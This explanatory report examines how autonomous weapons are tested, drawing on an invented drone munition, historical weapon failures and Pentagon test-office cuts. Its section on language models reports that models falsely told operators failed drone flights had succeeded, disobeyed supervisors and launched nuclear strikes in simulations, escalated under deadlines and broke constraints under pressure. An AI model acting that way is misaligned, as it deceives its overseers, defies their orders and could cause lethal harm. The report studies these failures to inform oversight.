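The method suits a command post better than a munition because it gathers some of the evidence after the system enters service. Staff at a command post can watch an agent for months and withdraw approval when the evidence expires. A Tern flies for forty minutes at most. If the radio link survived, its makers could compare logs from many flights, but each Tern would be gone before anyone had studied its log. The review also does not settle how to show that a person can supervise such a system.

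### Models flying drones and fighting simulated wars

Recent experiments with real drone commands found basic faults. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), language models controlled drones by calling software functions.

One task was to hold position for about ten seconds. Only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that, and 53 ended before eight seconds. The models had no clock and could let time pass only by calling another function. The Tern can't pull out in the last 2.2 seconds of its dive, so such a model should not be trusted to time an abort. The researchers recommend using ordinary code to handle deadlines instead.

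The models also told the operator that 62 of the 124 failed flights had succeeded. Some of these false reports repeated wrong information from the software tools, and in others the model made the error itself. Testers therefore need independent flight records, as do operators deciding whether to send a second munition. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) adds that a swarm can behave differently from run to run given identical inputs, which is why researchers increasingly report success rates over repeated runs.

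*WARBENCH* (2026) tested whether models follow the laws of war by giving them 136 written military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for legal compliance, at 92 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough for portable devices, scored 31 per cent. If the score is roughly the share of scenarios handled lawfully, even the best model broke the law in about 11 of the 136. Across all the models, disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent.

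The small model's low score matters because a munition that has to work alone may have room only for a small model. A large one may need a remote computer and a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Refusals were also a poor guide to lawfulness. No model refused any of the scenarios set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although these were as violent as the others. The Pentagon's definition of failure would also cover a weapon that refused lawful orders in one region but not another.

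*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules, and found "critical gaps". Written questions like these can reveal that a model doesn't know or apply a rule, but not whether it would recognise a hospital through a drone's camera.

Simulated crises have shown that a single condition can greatly change a model's behaviour. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini play national leaders, and scored their actions on a scale where 1,000 meant strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median escalation score was 175 in open-ended games but 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was about 850 in both. Only Gemini deliberately chose 1,000. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower action that a random accident in the simulation then escalated.

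Playing a president in a game is very different from steering a munition, and a model may treat the game as fiction. The result is still a warning to testers, because anyone who had tried GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have judged it the most restrained of the three models.

### Would newer models solve the problem?

Better models should make fewer mistakes, and the WARBENCH scores are consistent with that. But Opus 4.6 is both newer and much larger than Llama-3.2-3B, so the gap between their scores does not show how much models improve from one generation to the next.

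*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two experiments on escalation, which are the closest thing to a repeated test. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes in the experiment, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. The paper also cites a 2026 benchmark in which many frontier models broke their constraints under pressure, and newer generations were not reliably safer.

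None of these results shows a military failure rate falling over time. The figures for timing, false reports and legal compliance each come from a single study, so they can't show a trend, and they may already be out of date. To find out whether newer models fail less often, researchers would have to give each one the same tests, plus fresh tests that it could not have seen in training.

There appear to be no public figures on the failures that matter most for a weapon. These include how often a language model picks the wrong target in live trials with real sensors, how often an enemy's messages can mislead it, and how much its behaviour changes when it detects that it is being tested. It is not known whether the Pentagon has measured any of them in secret.

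Testing also takes longer as models improve. If a new model cut the rate of unlawful decisions from 8 per cent to just under 0.8 per cent, testers would need 373 decisions in a row without a violation to rule out a rate of 0.8 per cent or more, by the usual zero-failure calculation. WARBENCH has only 136 scenarios. The old model's record would be weak evidence about the new one, because a new Claude model replaces the old one completely.

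Testers can verify much more about a model that has a narrow job. Suppose the Tern kept its old classifier and the language model could only veto a dive, with separate software enforcing that limit. The model could not add a dive that the classifier had not approved, however strangely it behaved. An enemy might still manipulate the model into vetoing dives on real radars, which would make the Tern less effective. The safety argument would also fail if engineers lowered the classifier's threshold because they were relying on the model to catch the extra mistakes.

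## Do test results carry over to combat, and for how long?

A weapon's failure rate in combat depends partly on how common each set of conditions is:

combat failure rate = *q*₁*f*₁ + *q*₂*f*₂ + *q*₃*f*₃ + …

Here *f*₁ is the failure rate in the first set of conditions, and *q*₁ is the share of missions that take place in them. Testers can measure the failure rates in trials, at least for conditions they thought of. The shares depend on the enemy and on the weapon's own commanders, and both may change their behaviour once they have seen the weapon work. This is the main reason to doubt that anyone can estimate combat risk from a test record.

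### How combat departs from the trials

Suppose the Tern, the invented radar-hunting munition, finds 90 per cent of radars in the open, 70 per cent under nets and 15 per cent inside barns. If testers divide their trials equally, it finds 58 per cent overall. An enemy who learns about the barns will hide every radar in a barn, and the figure will drop to 15 per cent, although the Tern has not changed and all three measurements were right. Against such an enemy, the worst test result is a better guide than the average, but even that is too high if the testers missed a better hiding place. A radar in a barn can't detect much, though, so the Tern might still be useful for keeping radars there.

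Interactions with other systems can change how often a weapon fails. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the example of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of their value in minutes. According to the regulators' first account, one program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken hours to sell, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it. Others have disputed that account, and prosecutors later charged a trader with manipulating the market. But rival firms, like armies, keep their programs secret, so nobody could have tested them together beforehand. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no equivalent authority can halt a battle.

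Friendly systems can interact badly too. The day after the Tornado shootdown in 2003, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

Commanders also take weapons to new places and give them new jobs. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. The Pentagon's directive tells commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing. This instruction helps only if commanders notice that they are doing something new.

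### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14, the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo in 1941, failed badly in combat after apparently passing its tests. Its magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), an official Navy history, the Navy never tested a production torpedo against a real target before the war. It used exercise warheads, with a camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship.

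In combat, the torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic exploder often went off early, and its contact exploder often failed on impact. The faults made one another harder to detect, because a torpedo that passes under a ship or explodes early doesn't test the contact exploder. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance at first blamed submarine captains for the failures.

U.S. submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes before Admiral Charles Lockwood tested their running depth in June 1942, by having some fired through a fishing net and measuring the height of the holes. The Naval Submarine League recounts that the Bureau of Ordnance took until August to accept that the torpedoes ran too deep. The Pacific Fleet disconnected the magnetic exploders in June 1943, which exposed a fault in the contact exploder. Lockwood's staff dropped ten dummy warheads onto a steel plate, and seven were duds.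 The contact exploder was most likely to fail on a square hit, which captains tried hardest to achieve.

A University of Houston estimate puts the torpedo's failure rate at 50 to 80 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, the chance of ten successes in a row is about one in 1,000. Ten live shots would have cost roughly $1.6 million in today's money, at Cox's price. The Navy had a warning in 1926, when it fired two torpedoes with an earlier magnetic exploder at an old submarine and one passed underneath without exploding, according to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*.

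The Mark 14 is therefore poor evidence that tests can't predict combat, because the Navy had tested something too different from the weapon it sent to war. The Japanese did nothing to cause these faults, and tests with a net and a steel plate were enough to find two of them.

The effect of the faults on sinkings is harder to measure. American submarines sank about 612,000 tons of Japanese merchant shipping in 1942 and 1.3 million tons in 1943, on roughly the same number of patrols. Many historians attribute much of the increase to the torpedo repairs. Dienesch (2004), in *Radar and the American Submarine War, 1941-1945*, accepts that the repairs helped but argues that a new surface-search radar mattered more. Because several factors changed at once, the totals can't show how much each contributed.

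Combat records can also be wrong. Lockwood claimed about 4,000 ships sunk, while a joint Army-Navy committee counted 1,392, according to another Naval Submarine League article.

### Patriots against Scuds, and drones against jammers

The Patriot had never faced a Scud missile before the 1991 Gulf War, and people disagree on how well it did. The figures below come from Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* and two 1992 reports, *Operation Desert Storm* and *Postol's Video Analysis*, by GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

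| Who made the assessment | Patriot's success against Scuds |
|---|---|
| General Norman Schwarzkopf | 33 out of 33 |
| President George H. W. Bush | 41 out of 42 |
| US Army, at first | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, 50% in Israel |
| US Army, revised in 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel |
| GAO | Strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of cases, weaker evidence in another 16% |
| Steven Hildreth, Congressional Research Service | The Army's 1991 data would support one warhead kill |
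| Theodore Postol, MIT | No warheads destroyed |

GAO's 9 per cent counts only the engagements with good evidence that a Patriot destroyed a Scud, so the true success rate could have been higher. Postol relied on 140 television videos, which he admitted were a crude tool. Wreckage did not prove a hit, because some Scuds broke up by themselves. The main problem was that the Army had not collected performance data during the war. The claims of success still contributed to the overconfidence behind the 2003 shootdowns.

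In one undisputed failure in 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia searched the wrong part of the sky for a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a calculation error that grew the longer the system ran. The battery had been on for more than 100 hours, much longer than its designers expected. If the error grew steadily, a four-hour trial would have shown at most 4 per cent of it, but leaving a battery on for a week would have revealed the problem without launching a missile.

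Jamming in Ukraine is a better example of an enemy changing the conditions. It led Ukraine's security service to stop using the Altius drone in 2024, but no success rates were published, so outsiders can't tell how far the drone's performance fell. The drop could easily be large. A hypothetical drone might hit 90 per cent of its targets with a radio link and 20 per cent without one. It would hit 86.5 per cent overall in testing if jammers cut the link in one trial out of 20, but 34 per cent in combat if they cut it on four missions out of five.

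Here the tests could have supplied both the 90 and the 20. Planners would then need to estimate only how often the enemy will jam the link, and they could update that estimate during the war. They could not do this with a single average from the trials.

These cases suggest that tests are most misleading when they omit something that testers could have included. But the cases are not a representative sample, because historians and auditors rarely investigate a weapon that performed as its tests predicted.

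### Are some accidents inevitable?

Scharre argues that better tests will reduce failures but never eliminate them, so armies should also ask how much harm a faulty weapon could do before someone stops it. He calls this its *damage potential*. He gives no formula, but a simple version for a fleet that shares a fault would be

most wrong strikes = *N* × min(*m*, *rt*)

where *N* is the number of weapons in use, *m* is how many munitions each carries, *r* is how many targets it can attack in an hour, and *t* is how many hours people take to stop it. Fifty drones with eight missiles each, attacking up to six targets an hour, could make 150 wrong strikes in half an hour. If the radio link fails and nobody can stop them, they could make 400. Fifty Terns could make only 50, because each one can dive only once. Testers can measure the time it takes to stop a weapon even when its failures are too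 rare to count.

Scharre thinks human mistakes are less dangerous in this respect because thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same one. That is true of many mistakes, but Patriot crews had the same training and misplaced trust, and reviewers of a target list may all rely on the same outdated database.

His pessimism about testing comes from *normal accident theory*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and in which faults spread too quickly for people to step in. At Three Mile Island, a leaking seal led to the shutdown of two cooling pumps. The backup system could not help because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. All of this happened within 13 seconds,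 but the operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve.

Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations*, groups that run dangerous systems with few accidents, are more hopeful. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices they recommend, including backup channels, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training and learning from near misses. Scharre's example is SUBSAFE, a safety programme that the US Navy began after losing a submarine in 1963. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat since 1915, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13, so luck is very unlikely to explain the drop, though submarines also changed in other ways.

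Scharre doubts that every military unit and every country could copy SUBSAFE. Some of the recommended practices are also harder to apply to autonomous weapons. A second Tern provides little backup if it runs the same faulty software, and after launch there may be nobody close enough to the problem to use any authority.

The two theories conflict less than they appear to. Perrow predicts that an accident will happen eventually, but not how soon, so no finite safety record could refute his theory. Research on reliable organisations can show that accidents become rarer without showing that they stop. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes such disputes as differences between traditions. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both schools, and Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the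 lessons of reliable organisations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. They prefer to analyse the whole system, which is also the idea behind Leveson's method, STPA.

An army needs to know how often a weapon will fail and how bad the failures will be. Neither theory gives a number for this, so the claim that accidents are inevitable is not enough by itself to reject a weapon.

### Compared with what?

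A risky weapon may still be safer than the one it replaces. Soldiers also hit the wrong people, and some commit atrocities. Scharre acknowledges this and cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban was premature. In missile defence, people may be too slow, which is why more than 30 countries have systems that can fire automatically under supervision.

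But people also prevent mistakes. In 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a missile towards a suspected radar in Serbia when they saw what looked like a church. Three seconds before impact, they diverted the missile into an empty field. A fair comparison has to count the mistakes people prevent as well as the ones they make.

It also has to allow for the missions each weapon gets. Suppose that commanders sensibly keep a new autonomous weapon away from towns:

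| | Wrong strikes near towns | Wrong strikes in open country | All missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 80 of 800 (10%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8.2% |
| Autonomous weapon | 30 of 200 (15%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 4.6% |

The autonomous weapon looks much safer overall, although it is worse in both places. To compare the two properly, armies would need records of every mission, including the surroundings, the civilians nearby, the targets missed, the attacks called off and the losses on their own side. Someone would also have to check what each weapon hit. No such data appear to be public. Trials could fill part of the gap if testers gave the weapon and ordinary crews the same scenes.

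Supporters of fielding weapons quickly can point out that testing delays cost lives. Suppose that a new weapon would save ten lives a month, but there is a one in ten chance that it has a fault that would kill 200 people before anyone stopped it. Another month of tests has an even chance of finding the fault, if it exists. On average, that month saves

0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 lives

and costs about ten, so the decision is close. If the fault could kill only 20 people, waiting would be a mistake. The argument for speed is therefore strongest for weapons with little damage potential. It also assumes that the new weapon works, and the Navy saved money on testing the Mark 14 only to spend almost two years of war repairing it.

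### When must a weapon be tested again?

A test result can become outdated when engineers change the weapon, when commanders give it a new mission or when the enemy adapts. The Department of Defense's directive requires the military organisation that owns the weapon to monitor changes in the weapon's design and surroundings and to identify when they call for more tests. The department sets no fixed interval for retesting.

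Whenever the weapon is changed after its first operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features have not got worse and look for new *operating states*. The Tern's states might include searching, diving and aborting. If an update adds a state, such as waiting on the ground, testers study how the Tern behaves in it. The operational test office decides when this extra testing is necessary. If the update changes how the Tern moves between states, the whole system may have to go through operational testing again.

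The rules on operating states might not cover retraining a classifier. The Tern would search, dive and abort as before, but it might dive on different objects. The general rule on changes would still apply, although the directive does not specify whether accurate target recognition counts as a "critical safety feature".

The directive leaves another gap when an unmodified weapon faces a changed enemy. It requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if the countermeasures the weapon is likely to face go well beyond what officials considered. For an unmodified weapon, it appears to rely on monitoring alone.

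### An update that cancels some of the evidence

Suppose engineers retrain the Tern's classifier to find radars in snow and change nothing else. The new classifier takes 0.2 seconds longer to process each picture.

| Evidence from the old version | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|
| Every component worked in 96 of 100 flights | Mostly. The engine and fuze are the same, but the computer has more work to do |
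| A separate monitor kept the Tern inside its box | Yes, if the monitor does not share the classifier's computer |
| The classifier labelled 3,000 different trucks without a mistake | No. Testers need to run the new classifier |
| The Tern aborted in time when a car approached | Only after a new calculation and test |
| 12 of 60 crews missed a planted mistake | Doubtful. The new classifier may make different mistakes |

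The old Tern could not pull out during the last 2.2 seconds of its dive. The update for snow lengthens this to about 2.4 seconds, in which a car at 54 kilometres an hour travels 36 metres instead of 33. To keep cars 50 metres from the impact in any season, the Tern must now abort if one is within 86 metres of the target, so the old safety limit of 83 metres is too short.

Testers can recover some of the lost evidence with a *regression test*, which repeats old tests to see whether an update has broken anything. Here they would run the new classifier on the video of the 3,000 trucks. If the engineers had kept that video out of the retraining, a perfect score would be good evidence that the classifier handles similar trucks correctly, but not trucks in snow.

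Testers should also compare the versions case by case. If the old classifier got 950 of 1,000 test pictures right and the new one gets 960, the new one may have corrected 30 mistakes and introduced 20. If those 20 are all school buses mislabelled as radars, the new version could be more dangerous despite its higher score.

### Learning from weapons in service

An army can limit the harm from a bad update by *staged fielding*. It might send the updated Tern to one battery in open desert, then to several, and only later allow it near roads. The first stage needs enough flights to reveal uncommon faults. If a fault appears on one flight in 100, 20 flights have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing it. Leaving some units on the old version also prevents a new fault from affecting every Tern at once. But a slow start gives the enemy time to study the updated weapon before most units have it.

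Incident reports are useful only if armies also count the flights on which nothing went wrong, and if the people who write the reports can be honest without being punished. Some submarine captains disconnected the Mark 14's magnetic exploder against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Their reports made the weapon's record harder to understand. Automatic recordings would help, but the Tern destroys its own recorder, so it would have to transmit its last pictures or have another drone watch the attack.

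An army that keeps good records can check whether its test results have carried over to combat. If the Tern failed on 1 per cent of its trial flights and that rate holds in combat, it should fail about twice in 200 flights, and the chance of six or more failures is less than 2 per cent. Commanders could agree before the war to stop using the Tern if it fails six times in 200 flights, so that they don't have to argue about the limit while they are relying on the weapon.

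## Are government test offices able to find and report failures?

The programme office, the team that buys a weapon for an armed service, has good reasons to want the weapon to pass its tests. A failure can delay production, embarrass the officers in charge and give Congress a reason to cut its funding. The company that makes the weapon wants it to pass at least as much, and usually controls much of the data.

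Neither has to falsify anything to make a weapon look better than it is. Suppose the Tern, the invented radar-hunting munition, fails on four of 20 trial flights. The programme office excludes three of the failed flights because the wind was above the specified limit on one and the operators made mistakes on the other two. The Tern's failure rate drops from 20 per cent to 6 per cent, or one flight in 17. Each exclusion sounds reasonable, but winds above the limit can also occur in war, and the Pentagon's own definition of failure includes human error. Someone who gains nothing if the weapon passes needs to see the results of all 20 flights and decide which ones count.

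### What the operational test office can compel

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, partly because troops in Vietnam had died with jammed M16 rifles. The Army had known about the jamming but had not fixed it in the rush to issue the rifle, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The armed services still carry out the tests, and their testers "ultimately answer to the service", Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told the magazine. The office, which is outside the services, checks their test plans and results.

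Its strongest legal powers are over information. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the director can see any record in the department that the director considers necessary, including the data behind simulations, and can send observers to any operational test. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take concerns straight to the defence secretary. For major programmes, which are mostly the most expensive ones, the U.S. Code adds several rules:

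- Operational testing cannot start until the director approves the plan in writing.
- The director decides how many copies of the weapon the testers need.
- The maker's employees cannot help to run the main operational test, except in jobs they would also do in combat.
- A simulation cannot replace that test.
- Full-rate production cannot begin until the director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

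The defence secretary can order full production of a weapon even if the test office has just reported that it is ineffective. Officials told CNN that the office cannot enforce its findings or shut a programme down. The services can also use a weapon in the field before the office has reported on it, as the Navy did with its LRASM 1.1 anti-ship missile. The director must then submit the report "as soon as practicable".

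The office has less power over cheaper weapons. If the Tern were a small programme, the Army's own test agency would decide how many Terns the testers could fly. The director can gain the same control over a smaller programme's test plan by designating the programme as major.

### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support within seven days. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also limited it to one senior executive. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June.

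| | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes that the office oversees | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the cut in staff was somewhat smaller than the cut in posts. Even after the partial recovery, there were about 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from 2.1. This ratio is crude because some of the posts are administrative.

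Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee them, so a shorter list is not in itself evidence of neglect. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for four years, so ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain a drop of 92 in one year.

The loss of expertise may matter more than the number of posts lost. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now covered more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know well, or both. Military Times (2026) reports that electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. An officer who knows little about jamming may not notice that a drone passed its trials against an unrealistically weak jammer. Staffing has also recovered unevenly. By January 2026 the cyber team had nine of its original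 ten posts, but the land-warfare team had five of its 19.

When contractor support ended, the action officers lost the contractors' labour and had trouble getting the Pentagon's raw test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, manages that data. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they work on classified programmes.

The office's deputy directors used to rank roughly with two-star generals. The reorganisation abolished those posts and gave their duties to lower-ranking staff, in addition to their existing jobs. Rank matters more because the office can't stop a programme and has to persuade people instead, which puts a junior official with bad news about a general's weapon in a weak position.

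GAO also looked at the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these efforts, but in February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. Action officers worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational tests. It is unclear whether any service has done this, or how many of the 110 efforts involve autonomous weapons.

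GAO concluded that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. Much of its evidence comes from the office's remaining staff, who know the work best but also have reasons to want their colleagues back. GAO did not identify a confirmed case of a fielded weapon with an undetected fault, but that is not very reassuring. It finished its audit only 13 months after the order, and a fault that nobody looks for may stay hidden until the weapon fails in use.

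### Ten military AI projects

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, looked at whether AI projects follow the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo with six tenets, including verification and real-time monitoring. GAO surveyed ten officials, each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, so they were not all weapons.

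NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main counts:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after it entered service.

The first count is the least worrying, because a team that has identified a risk can test for it. It might be more useful to ask the other four teams how hard they had looked for risks. The third count is more serious for any project that becomes part of a weapon, because the Pentagon relies on monitoring to decide when a weapon needs more tests. Some projects were still at an early stage, though, so their officials may not have planned that far ahead.

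GAO selected ten of the 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February rather than drawing them at random, so its survey shows that these problems exist but not how common they are. Even if the sample had been random, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from 7 to 65 per cent of all projects, at 95 per cent confidence. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are not binding rules. An official who reported a mismatch was therefore not necessarily admitting a violation.

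The Pentagon has few people to help such teams. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and define who does what, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

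### The end of public test reports

On 30 July 2026 the operational test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Readers now officially need a Pentagon access card to see them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). But on 17 August the watchdog group POGO found that many of the files still opened for anyone who knew their web addresses, and it has published its own archive of them.

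Old reports are therefore still available, and the greater loss may be public access to future ones. A Pentagon official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether those would be made public. The law requires the office to send Congress its next report by 31 January 2027, in a version with no restrictions on distribution. POGO argues that another statute requires the department to post such reports online.

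The public firing counts for the LRASM and AARGM-ER missiles came from these annual reports. Without the next one, outsiders may not learn whether the Navy has fired either missile again or what happened. Each report must also assess any waivers of test requirements. The link to the office's current list of programmes requires an access card too, so outsiders can't easily check which autonomous weapons it oversees.

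The Pentagon says that an adversary could use AI to combine unclassified details from many reports into a profile of American weaknesses. This is plausible. If one report mentions that a drone struggles without satellite navigation and another gives the date of a planned fix, an enemy learns how long jamming is likely to work. But hiding the old reports does little good when copies are already public. For new reports, the office could put such details in a classified version and still publish how many shots it watched and whether they were enough.

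The test office has kept a report off the Pentagon's public website before, although people could still get a printed copy. Tom Christie, its director from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie wanted the reports back online. In July the Pentagon also blocked the release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter, the first such refusal in two decades of F-35 reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026).

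### The argument over the cuts

In his memo, Hegseth argued for a smaller office because an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and because removing them would save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made a broader argument for speed, saying "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The idea is that troops are in more danger from waiting years for a weapon than from receiving an imperfect one.

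That can be true of a weapon that merely misses. But if a weapon might mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, fielding it early also creates operational risk, and the people harmed may not be the ones who chose to take that risk.

The claim of duplication is partly right, since the services have their own test agencies. Officials told CNN that the office is not redundant because it is the only independent auditor that covers every service. The dispute would be easier to settle if the Pentagon published its review. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts. The department had also missed a legal deadline to report how the cuts had affected testing.

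The saving is about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Pentagon proposed for 2027. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments have found no undue delays or costs from the office's testing. Programmes blame some of their delays on problems found in tests, but removing the office would avoid those delays only by leaving the problems in the weapon.

Some critics suspect that the cuts were retaliation for the test office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. An earlier letter from Warren's office cites press reports that make this claim. The Pentagon told CNN that the cuts had nothing to do with Golden Dome, and no public evidence shows which account is true.

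Restoring the posts would not solve everything. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the annual reports had mostly stopped being sharply critical before the cuts, and no longer let readers tell good weapons from bad ones. Testers can also find a fault that no one fixes, as happened with the Patriot.

### Proposals for reform

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), published six months before the audit of the test office, argues that testers should join a programme much earlier. It compared Pentagon policies with the methods of leading companies, which test a product repeatedly during development and keep asking users for feedback. GAO found that the policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices.

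A tester involved early in the Tern's design might ask for it to transmit the classifier's score for every vehicle it passes. This feature would be easy to add during design but expensive to add to a finished munition. Without the scores, testers would learn only about the mistakes that ended in a dive. But testers who helped shape a weapon may be reluctant to condemn it. The office could have one person advise the designers and another judge the result, but that takes more staff.

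GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, which was for the Navy to require continuing feedback from users. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and the Pentagon expects to finish the last policy changes in January 2028.

Shared test tools would reduce the office's dependence on the organisations it checks. CNAS has called for common, validated simulators, and GAO suggests that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data. Such a store would have prevented the two-month gap in 2025. It would also let testers compare a weapon's latest results with its earlier ones without asking the maker for them.

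GAO raised two other questions for Congress. One is whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes, which would make it harder for a service to avoid scrutiny by choosing a different purchasing process. The other is whether the director has enough authority over the office's staffing and the rank of its leaders. Congress has already required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but Responsible Statecraft reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027.

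The advocacy group ARI wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The government has the most bargaining power then, because it can still decline to buy the weapon and no general has yet promised it to the troops. But before a contract there may be only a prototype, and most of the data will belong to the company. A certificate would also cover only the version the certifiers examined, and engineers may retrain the weapon's classifier several times before delivery.

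A two-stage purchase would avoid some of these problems. The Pentagon could pay for a small batch, have government testers try it against targets the company had not seen, and sign the production contract only if the batch met a standard set beforehand. Small companies could then compete without paying for the trials. The Pentagon would still have to find the testers, because an operational test office with 45 civilian posts and 173 programmes could not test every new drone.
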